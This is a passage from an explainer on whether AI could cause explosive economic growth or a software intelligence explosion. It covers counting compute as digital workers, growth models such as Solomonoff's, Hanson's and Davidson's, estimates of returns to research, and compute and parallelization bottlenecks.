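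The forecast also suggests that computing is unlikely to be the main limit, because demand will run out first. But Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Millions of additional digital workers would have to compete with existing customers for chips.

### Do the copies add up to a workforce?

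Multiplying the number of workers per chip by the number of chips assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much work. This is nearly true for a job that splits into separate pieces, such as translating a million letters. It is less true for research and most other skilled work.

Some tasks are beyond an AI system no matter how much computing it uses or how many copies of it run. Epoch therefore warns that its estimate does not mean OpenAI could do the jobs of 7 million people. In a recent example from Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's own debugging problems that experienced researchers could solve in hours or days. As AI systems take on more tasks, the count of digital workers becomes a better guide to the number of people they could replace.

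AI skills are also uneven compared with a person's. GPT-5 could translate a text using far fewer tokens than a human translator would need, but it used up to a million tokens on an hour's worth of software work. Converting computing power into a single number of workers averages out these differences. Chan and colleagues also observe that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. If so, a small improvement in ability could be worth more than many extra copies.

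Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that 101 people each have a 60% chance of judging a question correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If all 101 are exact copies that always agree, the majority will be right 60% of the time. Most cases lie somewhere between. When people or machines average their estimates of some quantity, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, n of them are as good as

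n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, a million copies are no better than ten independent judges. Companies can vary the instructions or use several different models, which lowers ρ. The problem is also much smaller when a computer or an experiment can check each answer, because then only one copy has to be right.

Another objection is that people's abilities depend on more than their brains. Human brains have not obviously improved in 20,000 years, and some groups at that time had brains 15 to 20% larger than today's average. Since then, the number of people has grown, along with their tools, written knowledge and institutions. If the world of 1950 had suddenly lost its engines and telephones, growth would have stopped, even with every brain intact. A chip with a brain's computing power does not come with a laboratory, suppliers or experienced colleagues.

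This is a good reason not to treat an extra brain equivalent as an extra scientist. It applies less to AI systems that have learned from much of the world's writing and can use existing software, though even these start without physical equipment or skills that nobody has written down.

Copies also have advantages that people lack. Each new scientist needs about twenty years of education, whereas a company can train a model once and run as many copies as it has chips for. Epoch argues that if millions of digital workers learned from their work and shared what they learned, they could gain missing skills very quickly. People share knowledge by teaching one another, which is slow. This argument assumes that the systems can keep learning after training ends. Sharing everything would make the copies more alike, and so more likely to make the same errors.

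The other advantage is speed. At 100 tokens a second, the rate 01.me assumes, a model produces text about 12 times as fast as a person thinks. Running day and night, it could do a 2,000-hour working year of pure thought in a week. This matters for work that people must do in sequence, where hiring more of them does not help. Counting digital workers makes one fast copy equal to twelve slow ones, so it underestimates AI for such work. However, faster thinking does not shorten experiments.

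### What the count is useful for

The method is most useful for checking whether computing power would be a limit if the software existed. By Grace's median figure, it would have been in 2016, when even perfect software would have added fewer than 2,000 minds. Whether it would be now depends on the job. Epoch puts the total staff of the leading AI developers at around 10,000 people, and even the 5 million brain equivalents in the more realistic row of the table are hundreds of times that number. But the world's working population is more than 100 times Epoch's 7 million digital workers. If AI systems could do everything people do, there might be enough chips for AI research long before there were enough for the whole economy.

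For an employer, cost matters more than the number of digital workers. Epoch estimated that an hour of debugging cost $50 to $100 when a software engineer did it and $1 to $10 when GPT-5 did. A difference that large could affect tens of millions of jobs, even if the number of digital workers stayed the same.

*AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference* does the calculation in reverse, starting with the amount of human labour that AI might replace and working out how much energy this would take. At Milkweed's rate, replacing a billion knowledge workers would take about 167 million H100 equivalents running day and night. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power for 1.74 million H100 equivalents, so 167 million would need about 180 gigawatts with similar chips.

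The rate of growth is more certain than the number of brain equivalents, because an error in B changes every year's count by the same factor. If the world's stock of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would go from 50 million brain equivalents to 8.3 billion, one for every living person, in less than six years. With B at 10^17 instead of 10^15, this would take almost eleven years. But chips have become only about 30% more cost-effective each year, so most of the growth has come from higher spending. Epoch expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year for five more years, annual investment would rise to about a quarter of today's world output.

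## What happens when computers are added to the population in a growth model?

The simplest way to turn a count of human brain equivalents into a growth forecast is to add it to the number of people:

L = H + M

The research input is L = H + M, where H is the number of human researchers and M is the number of computer brain equivalents doing research. L goes into the ideas production function, A' = δ L^λ A^(1−β). Adding H and M is a strong assumption because it means one brain equivalent can replace one person in everything a researcher does, so a large enough M could make up for having no people at all.

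### Buying researchers

Alexander, who credits most of the argument to Paul Christiano, says that extra output used to produce extra people, some of whom had new ideas. When birth rates fell, extra output went into education and machinery instead. Tractors replaced a great deal of human muscle but could not invent anything. AI that does research would make it possible to turn extra output into more inventors again.

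Such an AI would not have to be much smarter than a person, but it would have to replace researchers rather than just help them. In a reply to a reader, Alexander points out that if one AI doubles a researcher's progress, giving that researcher a second AI will not triple it. An assistant therefore raises δ only once, and the loop continues only if more spending can keep adding researchers.

Davidson dates the break in the loop to about 1880, when birth rates in the richest countries began to fall despite rising incomes. Growth might also have stopped accelerating for another reason, such as ideas becoming much harder to find. In several growth models that Davidson checked, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if higher output had still produced more people, even with the diminishing returns that economists have measured. Without that link, growth would have stopped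 accelerating even if ideas had been much easier to find. This favours the birth-rate explanation, though only if the models are roughly right.

### A worked example

If ten million brain equivalents started doing research, they would roughly double the research workforce, since the world has about ten million human researchers (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). The same paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. If M, the number of brain equivalents, grew from ten million at that pace, it would reach 53 million after two years and pass eight billion, roughly the number of people alive, after about eight years.

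The effect on technology depends on a race between the workforce and the growing difficulty of research. The growth rate of technology is δ L^λ A^(−β). If L grows at a rate n, then L^λ grows at λn, and if technology grows at a rate g, then A^(−β) shrinks at βg. Growth is steady when the two cancel, which gives

g = λn/β

One published estimate for the American economy is β = 3.1, with λ set to 1. Each doubling of technology then takes 8.6 times as many researchers. If the workforce grows 1% a year, technology grows only about 0.3% a year. If the workforce grows 2.3-fold a year, its continuously compounded growth rate is 83%, and technology's is about 27%, which amounts to a 31% rise over a full year.

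Technology takes several years to reach this pace. The table assumes that there are ten million human researchers throughout and that technology was growing 1% a year just before the machines arrived.

| Year | Human brain equivalents | Technology growth, continuously compounded | Level of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 2% | 1 |
| 2 | 53 million | 5% | 1.07 |
| 4 | 280 million | 14% | 1.3 |
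| 6 | 1.5 billion | 22% | 1.8 |
| 8 | 7.8 billion | 26% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 41 billion | 27% | 5.1 |

This is explosive growth without a singularity. The growth rate rises quickly and then levels off, after which technology grows exponentially.

The number of brain equivalents at the start doesn't appear in λn/β, so uncertainty about the brain's computing power affects the date much more than the eventual speed. If a brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, M reaches any given size five and a half years later. The exponents do affect the speed, and halving λ would halve it.

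The example also assumes that the number of chips keeps growing 2.3-fold a year, regardless of cost. Even if chips kept getting cheaper at the recent pace, spending on them would equal all of today's world output in about eight years, around the time that M passed the human population. The trend could continue that long only if chips became cheaper much faster or the economy grew enormously.

### When output pays for the chips

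The machines could produce that growth themselves if they could do both research and ordinary work. Suppose they do nearly all the work, so that people no longer add much to the total.

1. Output depends on technology and the number of machine workers, so Y = AM in suitable units. Twice as many workers with twice as many chips produce twice as much.
2. The economy spends a share s of its output on chips, at a price p for each brain equivalent. So M' = sAM/p, and the growth rate of the workforce is sA/p.
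3. The workforce improves technology through the ideas production function, which raises A.

Steady growth is now impossible, because a workforce growing at a constant rate would improve technology, and by step 2 the workforce would then have to grow faster. Solving the equations gives hyperbolic growth towards a date T, with technology A proportional to 1/(T − t) and the workforce M proportional to 1/(T − t)^((1+β)/λ). With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, technology doubles and the workforce grows 17-fold each time the time left before T halves.

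For example, suppose each machine worker produces $60,000 a year, the economy spends a fifth of this output on chips, and the chips for another worker cost $30,000. The workforce then grows 40% a year. On the hyperbolic path, technology grows about a quarter as fast, at 10%, and the singularity is about ten years away. Five years later, both growth rates have doubled. The example ignores wear on the chips, the time needed to build factories, and everything else an economy uses.

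Land, energy or some other input that is hard to expand might mean that doubling the machines less than doubles output. If output rises with M^d, where d is below 1, growth is still hyperbolic as long as

λ/β + d > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu derive this condition in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). With the values above, λ/β is about 0.32, so d must be above 0.68. The condition is Kremer's, λ > β(1 − α), with chips in place of people and d in place of α.

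The condition is much easier to satisfy than λ > β, which applies when the number of researchers rises only in proportion to technology. It is easier because machine workers can produce more machine workers even before technology improves. With β at 3.1, λ would be far too small to satisfy λ > β.

People could do this too, but far more slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that biology limits human population growth to a few per cent a year, and that in growth models of this kind output can't grow much faster than the workforce for long. This limit would explain why no large economy has ever sustained explosive growth, but it would not apply to an economy that could manufacture its workers.

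### Solomonoff's growing community

An early version of the combined workforce appears in Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. It starts when machines can match people at computer science, and has two equations:

C' = Rx

x'/x = 0.173 C

C is the size of the community of computer scientists, counting both people and machines, and it starts at 1. R is yearly spending on machines, and R = 1 is enough to buy machines equal to the whole human community at the initial price. The computing power that a dollar buys is x. The constant 0.173 makes x double every four years when C stays at 1, which was Solomonoff's estimate of the actual rate at the time. When C reaches 2, the doubling time falls to two years.

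Together the equations give C' = 0.087(C² − 1) + R. Once C is large, this is almost the same as von Foerster's equation for population, and C becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R. This takes about 4.5 years for R = 1, 11.0 years for R = 0.1 and 21.4 years for R = 0.01. Solomonoff's printed figures, which Sandberg repeats, are 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years. They are slightly too high, but the error makes no practical difference.

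Spending is constant in this model, so all the acceleration comes from cheaper computing. The second equation is an ideas production function with λ = 1 and β = 0, which means progress never becomes harder. If β were 1, the same spending would produce only exponential growth. With constant spending, a singularity requires λ > β, so Solomonoff's result depends much more on the assumption about diminishing returns than does the result of the model in which part of output is spent on chips.

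Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would cost $10,000 by 2025. Ten thousand such machines would then cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year on them would make R equal to 0.1, and the model would reach infinity about 11 years later. The hardware forecast was good. An H100, which matches Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, cost around $30,000 in 2023, and most of the difference from $10,000 is inflation.

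Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, but he expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, enough to produce a century's worth of inventions in one year. Continued price falls would depend on undiscovered technologies, which he admitted he was taking on faith.

In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that a single large machine could be far more productive than many separate scientists, because its parts could share information without putting it into words. This would make λ greater than 1.

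Sandberg also summarizes a version of Moravec's model in which people add to knowledge at a constant rate alongside computers. For a long time, people contribute nearly all the new knowledge and computer speed doubles at regular intervals, so data from this period would give almost no warning of a singularity. The singularity comes one of these doubling times after the computers' contribution equals the human one.

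### Hanson's machine intelligence

In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) announced a model that applies the same addition to the whole economy, where total labour is human labour plus the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace human workers. The full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, distinguishes these machines from ordinary computers, which make workers more productive but cannot replace them.

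Output in the model depends on labour with an exponent of 0.25, ordinary capital with 0.5 and ordinary computers with 0.02. Computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. When machines take over the work, the economy can buy labour at computer prices, so labour's exponent is added to that of computers, raising it from 0.02 to 0.27.

| | People do the work | Machines do the work |
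|---|---|---|
| General technology | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Human population growth of 1.5%, times its exponent | 0.4% | 0 |
| Fall in computer prices, times their exponent | 0.7% | 9.4% |
| Total | 2.1% | 10.4% |
| Divide by | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Growth of output | 4.3% a year | 45% a year |

The division accounts for reinvestment. Extra output buys more capital and computers, which produce more output. The effect is stronger when the economy can buy labour too. World output would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If computing becomes only 30% more cost-effective each year, as AI chips recently have, the same formula gives annual growth of about 35%.

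Growth in this version jumps to a higher rate and stays there, because technology improves at a speed set outside the model. Hanson chose this to keep the estimates conservative. In a variation, technology improves as the economy gains experience of production. Lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241, with machines taking over the difference, cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Lowering it to 0.24 makes growth accelerate without limit. It isn't plausible that so much depends on machines taking over 4% of labour's contribution. The chosen numbers start the economy very close to the point where growth accelerates, so this variation is a poor guide to how much automation would be needed to reach it.

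In Hanson's model, once machines can replace people, wages fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years. People could still become richer if they kept their share of the capital. Wages could also rise if customers valued some services only when a person provided them. If such services kept a fifth of labour's original exponent, output would double every 27 months rather than every 18.

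### Fast growth, slow growth or neither

Davidson examined a much wider range of growth models and found that most of them predict explosive growth if AI can replace human workers. Without AI, the same ideas production function predicts that growth will slow if the number of researchers grows more slowly as population growth declines, because the long-run growth rate, λn/β, falls with the growth rate of researchers, n. Davidson thought there was about a 75% chance that this kind of model correctly explains recent growth, and concluded that both stagnation and explosive growth were plausible this century.

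Steady growth is surprisingly hard to explain. Most models that produce it without relying on population growth do so only if some exponent has exactly the right value. Growth accelerates if the exponent is slightly higher and fades if it is slightly lower. Davidson found one model that avoids this problem, in which new firms keep dividing the research budget among themselves, but it implies that the number of firms should grow faster than the population. A century of steady growth is therefore weaker evidence about the next century than it seems, though none of this proves that growth will change.

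Most economists would probably have disagreed in 2021. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. The survey gave them growth rates for the twentieth century but did not mention AI or earlier history. They rated their own expertise at about six out of ten.

Davidson estimated a more than 10% chance of explosive growth this century. This came from multiplying a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of over a third that explosive growth follows if it does. After five more years of AI progress, the 30% figure looks much too low. If it were close to 100%, the same reasoning would give an overall chance of over a third.

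Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth about as likely as not if AI can do most or all economic tasks, and think that anything below 20% is unreasonably low. One of their arguments doesn't need any new ideas at all. They hold technology constant and suppose that output depends on workers with an exponent of 0.7 and other capital with 0.3. Machine workers then make the economy grow by at least 30% a year if

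p ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the price of a machine worker, p, at $15,000, assuming the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s. The share of output that the economy saves and invests, s, would then have to be only 20%. At 10^16 FLOP/s, s would have to be 100%.

The $15,000 is the cost of running a brain equivalent for a year, but the formula requires the price of the chips. On the paper's assumptions, the chips cost about $19,000 per brain and the required saving rate is 23%. That assumes an H100 performs 4 × 10^15 operations per second, which is its speed on 8-bit numbers. At its 16-bit speed of 10^15, the chips cost $75,000 per brain and the economy would have to save 62% of its output. If prices kept falling at the recent pace, the required rate would drop to 25% in about five years. Replacing worn-out chips would raise the required saving rates, while software that needed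 less computing than a brain would lower them.

The argument therefore depends on the cost of machine workers, because the workforce can expand only if it earns enough to pay for more of them. The steady-state formula λn/β does not depend on this cost because it takes the growth of the workforce as given.

### Train once, copy many times

Epoch AI points out that growth could also accelerate because companies can train a model once and then run many copies of it. Solomonoff noted in 1985 that the first intelligent machine would be very expensive to train and the next one very cheap, because the first machine's memory could be copied.

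Suppose that a company doubles its chips. It can run twice as many copies, which doubles output. It can also train the next model with twice as much computing, which should make each copy more productive. Epoch AI writes this as

output ∝ I × T^c

where I is the computing that runs the copies, T is the computing that trained the model, and c measures how well training can substitute for running costs. Techniques that trade one for the other suggest that c is around 1, though this is quite uncertain. If c is 1, doubling both kinds of computing quadruples output.

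Epoch AI then imagines an economy in which AI systems make only computer chips, half of which train models while the other half run them. The stock of chips grows at a faster rate as training accumulates, so growth is hyperbolic. If the stock starts out growing at 50% a year, with c = 1 and Epoch AI's starting values, it becomes infinite after 3.14 years. At a constant 50%, continuously compounded, it would have grown only about fivefold by then. This economy has no scientists making discoveries, so the usual objection that ideas become harder to find does not apply directly.

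More training can reduce the compute needed to run a model only by a few factors of ten, and past some point it does not make the model better at a given task. A model can't produce a token with less than about one operation, however much it is trained. Epoch AI concludes that the effect could last for some number of doublings but not forever. The economic model also assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much useful work and that prices do not fall as output rises. Both assumptions are doubtful for research.

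### Research effort after parity

The worked example with 2.3-fold growth counts only new chips, but MacAskill and Moorhouse also count better software. They estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing available to run models grows 2.5-fold. The number of equally capable AI researchers that companies could run would therefore grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%.

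Falling costs increase only the number of AI workers at a fixed level of ability, but once AI can do a human researcher's job, that level is the relevant one. Starting from 100,000 and growing 25-fold a year, the number of AI researchers would pass the ten million human researchers in about 17 months and the world's population in three and a half years. MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 to allow for duplicated effort. With those values, λn/β gives technology growth of about 100% a year, continuously compounded, compared with 1.25% from human researchers alone.

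They don't expect 25-fold growth to continue for long. Much of the gain in software comes from ever larger training runs, which could grow perhaps another 10,000-fold before reaching limits such as the electricity supply. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers, and AI does not speed up its own development. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

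They calculate that this would raise technology about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate. Solving the same equation in continuous time gives about 33-fold, or 280 years. Both results far exceed what they call "a century in a decade", which would require research effort to grow only about 600-fold.

The equation is least reliable when the workforce grows this much. Economists estimated its exponents from a period in which the number of researchers rose about 20-fold, and the scenario applies them to a ten-million-fold increase. Additional researchers also add very little once all the remaining work has to happen in sequence.

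MacAskill and Moorhouse tried a version in which progress rises only with the logarithm of the workforce. Technology then grows by about 20% a year after the workforce increases ten-million-fold, even if ideas never become harder to find. They accept that if ideas do become harder to find, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

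## Would AI research speed itself up or run into diminishing returns?

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast relies partly on new chips, which take years to design and manufacture. AI systems could also speed up their own development by finding better algorithms for existing chips. Chan and colleagues focus on this possibility, known as a software intelligence explosion, because a company can put an improved model to work on its successor almost immediately.

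### A feedback loop on fixed chips

Suppose that AI systems do all the research at an AI company, and that the company has a fixed amount of computing power, C. Let A be the efficiency of its software, meaning the amount of research that each unit of computing power can do. The research workforce is then L = CA, and the ideas production function becomes

A' = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent of A is the same as in other cases where the workforce rises in proportion to technology, so growth is again hyperbolic only if λ is larger than β. More chips speed up progress but don't change the shape of the growth curve.

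Researchers usually discuss the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles. With returns of 2, doubling the workforce eventually makes software four times as efficient, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers. With returns of a half, software becomes only 1.4 times as efficient, which is too little to double the workforce again.

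Ord points out that this is really a model of a labour explosion, because A measures only how cheaply the company can run researchers of a given ability. Companies would also make their systems more capable, so the model may understate what could happen.

The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between them determines how quickly it accelerates. Chan and colleagues give an example where λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, the averages for three areas of AI research. Software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as it was at the start.

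However, λ is supposed to be at most 1. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe when researchers duplicate one another's work. The data constrain the ratio better than they constrain either exponent alone, so a useful check is to repeat the calculation with the same ratio and a lower λ.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
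|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 months | 3,900-fold |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 91% | 44 months | 15 million-fold |

The equation produces a singularity in all three rows. In the last row, though, software would have to become 15 million times as efficient to make progress ten times as fast, and its efficiency might well reach a limit first. Chan and colleagues accept that the returns must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how far away that point is.

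### How large are the returns?

When technology and the research workforce both grow steadily, g = λn/β. Dividing the growth rate of the technology, g, by the growth rate of research effort, n, therefore gives an estimate of the returns to research, λ/β.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues applied this idea to many industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew about 35% a year, while research effort on chips rose 18-fold, or about 7% a year. The returns were therefore about 5, which makes β 0.2 if λ is 1. The β of 3.1 for the American economy comes from the same paper and implies returns of 0.32. Bloom's group measured effort by research spending, which covers equipment as well as people, so the returns to adding people alone would be lower.

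Estimates for software fall between these two figures. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) covers chess programs, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covers three areas of AI. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought) uses data on computer vision, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) is mainly about the cost of running language models.

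| Estimate | Technology | Returns (λ/β) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. The ranges also don't account for several problems with the data.

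Ho and Whitfill counted as researchers only the people who had published papers in an area. This misses ideas from neighbouring fields and company researchers who don't publish. The error matters only if the missing group grew at a different rate from the counted one, but nobody has good data on whether it did.

A larger problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the same period. Some algorithms, including the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more when a company trains large models. Tadepalli cites a study that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. About 2,700-fold of it came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, which leaves 2.6-fold from everything else. If only the 2.6-fold gain counted, software would have improved about 9% a year, and with Tadepalli's figure for growth in research staff, the returns would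 be about 0.1. That estimate is surely too pessimistic, because a company with a large fixed stock of chips would keep the benefit of algorithms that work well at its scale. But it could not count on new gains of the kind that came from increasing computing power.

Other omissions push the estimates down. Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, such as better ways of using tools. They also measure the cost of training models, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running them. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realize, and they call for experiments.

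### Feedback through hardware and the wider economy

AI can also do research on chips and in every other field. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which advances in one field help others. Better software and chips create a technological feedback loop by giving every automated field more AI researchers. Higher output also creates an economic feedback loop by paying for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

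A simplified version of the condition, with λ = 1, shows how the loops add up:

f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_G/((1 − a)β_G) + f_Y > 1

Each f is the share of one kind of work that AI does, and the subscript identifies the kind: software research (S), hardware research (H), general research (G) or the production of ordinary goods and services (Y). Each term is the percentage by which the AI workforce eventually grows through one channel after an initial 1% increase.

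- f_S/β_S is the software channel. A 1% larger AI workforce raises research effort by f_S per cent, and dividing by β_S allows for ideas getting harder to find.
- f_H/β_H is the same calculation for the computing power that a dollar buys.
- f_G/((1 − a)β_G) covers general technology, which raises output and so pays for more chips. Capital's share of income, a, is about a third, and dividing by 1 − a allows for reinvestment.
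- f_Y covers AI workers who produce goods and services directly, which also pays for more chips.

If the terms add up to more than 1, each round of growth leads to a larger one. The table uses a β of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the whole economy.

| Where AI does a share f of the work | Sum of the terms | Share needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | f | More than 100% |
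| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | 17% |
| All research and production | 7.5f | 13% |

The thresholds are low almost entirely because hardware has a low β. Even if AI does all software research, that alone is only borderline for a singularity, so automating a little of the work in other sectors can be enough to cause one. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. In the simplified condition, the terms for that case add up to about 1.3.

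Explosive growth could be slow to appear even after automation crosses the 13% threshold. At 13% automation, a thousandfold increase in the AI workforce raises research effort only about 2.5-fold. The hardware loop is also slow, because a better chip design has no effect until somebody has manufactured and installed the chips.

The simplified condition also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between AI and human work, which means that AI work can make up for a shortage of human work. If the elasticity is lower, the tasks that only people can do will limit overall progress. Davidson and colleagues find that these bottlenecks don't overturn their result as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough.

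Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop alone could sustain acceleration, compared with about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. The loops that seem most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest.

### Cheaper researchers and better ones

The equation L = CA assumes that enough mediocre researchers can replace one genius. To avoid this assumption, Tadepalli splits AI progress into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work each unit of computing power does on those tasks.

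Research accelerates only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the people doing the remaining tasks eventually limit the pace of research. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, unlimited computing power would make research about six times as productive if AI could do half the tasks, and 35 times as productive if it could do three-quarters. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same computing power over more tasks, and its AI workforce does not grow.

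Each part has its own returns, and both must be above 1.

1. The efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli puts these at 92% and 86% a year, continuously compounded, so the returns are 1.07.
2. The capability returns depend on how fast the share of tasks that only people can do is shrinking. Tadepalli infers this from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The horizon doubled about every 131 days after 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software rather than extra computing power.
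3. To convert the horizon into a share of tasks, he uses the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests. They suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that remains. The capability returns come out at 3.45.

Capability is therefore well above the threshold, while efficiency is barely above it. If the efficiency returns were about 6% lower, an explosion could not happen in the model, however fast capability improved.

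Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from the range of published evidence. Efficiency passed its threshold in 56% of the runs, capability in 85%, and both in 49%. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are noisy and come from past AI development. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the runs, which is a more robust finding. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

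The capability estimate may be too high. It assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon, even though AI succeeds at tasks of that length only 50% of the time. It also assumes that METR's tasks have the same mix of lengths as real research. On the other hand, the model could underestimate AI's effect on research. It would treat an AI system that chose research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at a task it could already do, but such a system might transform the whole programme of research.

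### Are researchers or experiments the limit?

Tadepalli sets aside no computing power for experiments. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, often many of them, and a company with a million AI researchers and the same number of chips could not give each researcher much computing power for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as another elasticity of substitution, between researchers and computing power for experiments. If this elasticity is above 1, more thinking can replace experiments, perhaps because researchers design them better or choose more promising ones. The condition for acceleration is still λ > β. If the elasticity is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments eventually limits progress. Acceleration would then require ideas to get easier to find, in which case human researchers could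 have produced an explosion without AI.

The elasticity estimate comes from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their spending between staff and computing as prices changed. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, well above the threshold.

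But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the latest models, which have grown enormously. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing in near-frontier experiments instead of raw operations, each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, and they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Better algorithms don't solve the problem in this version, because they make the experiments and the full-sized models cheaper by the same proportion.

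The two results come from the same 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, which seriously weakens the second result. The data cannot show which version is right.

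Even an elasticity below 1 could allow a large acceleration before experiments became the limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make progress about 30 times as fast. If researchers and computing have equal weight in the formula, the maximum speedup is twofold at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 500-fold at 0.9, so a small error in the elasticity can change the answer greatly. One reason to doubt the low values is that AI companies have already changed their ratio of computing to staff by several orders of magnitude without either becoming an absolute limit. This argument is weaker if progress depends on near-frontier experiments.

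Much depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that AI might find ways to extrapolate more. If a reliable test needed only a thousandth of the computing power of a full training run, a company could run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full run.

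Training data could also become scarce. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Models can learn mathematics and programming from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers. Much AI research offers similarly quick feedback, but progress in biology would depend more on slow and expensive laboratory experiments.

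Even with enough chips for every experiment, some would still have to be done in order. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. However many engineers there are, they cannot finish in ten minutes, because they have to try one improvement and see the result before they can plan the next.

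The ideas production function sets no limit on how much research effort can be usefully applied at once. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers always make progress ten times as fast, whether the workforce starts at a thousand or a billion. Trammell adds a limit, which applies to both people and machines and rises with better technology, such as faster chips, accurate simulators and software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

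If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. AI researchers can share code and records far more easily than people can, so the ceiling would probably jump when AI took over research. Nobody has measured how fast it would rise after that. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

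### The length of a generation

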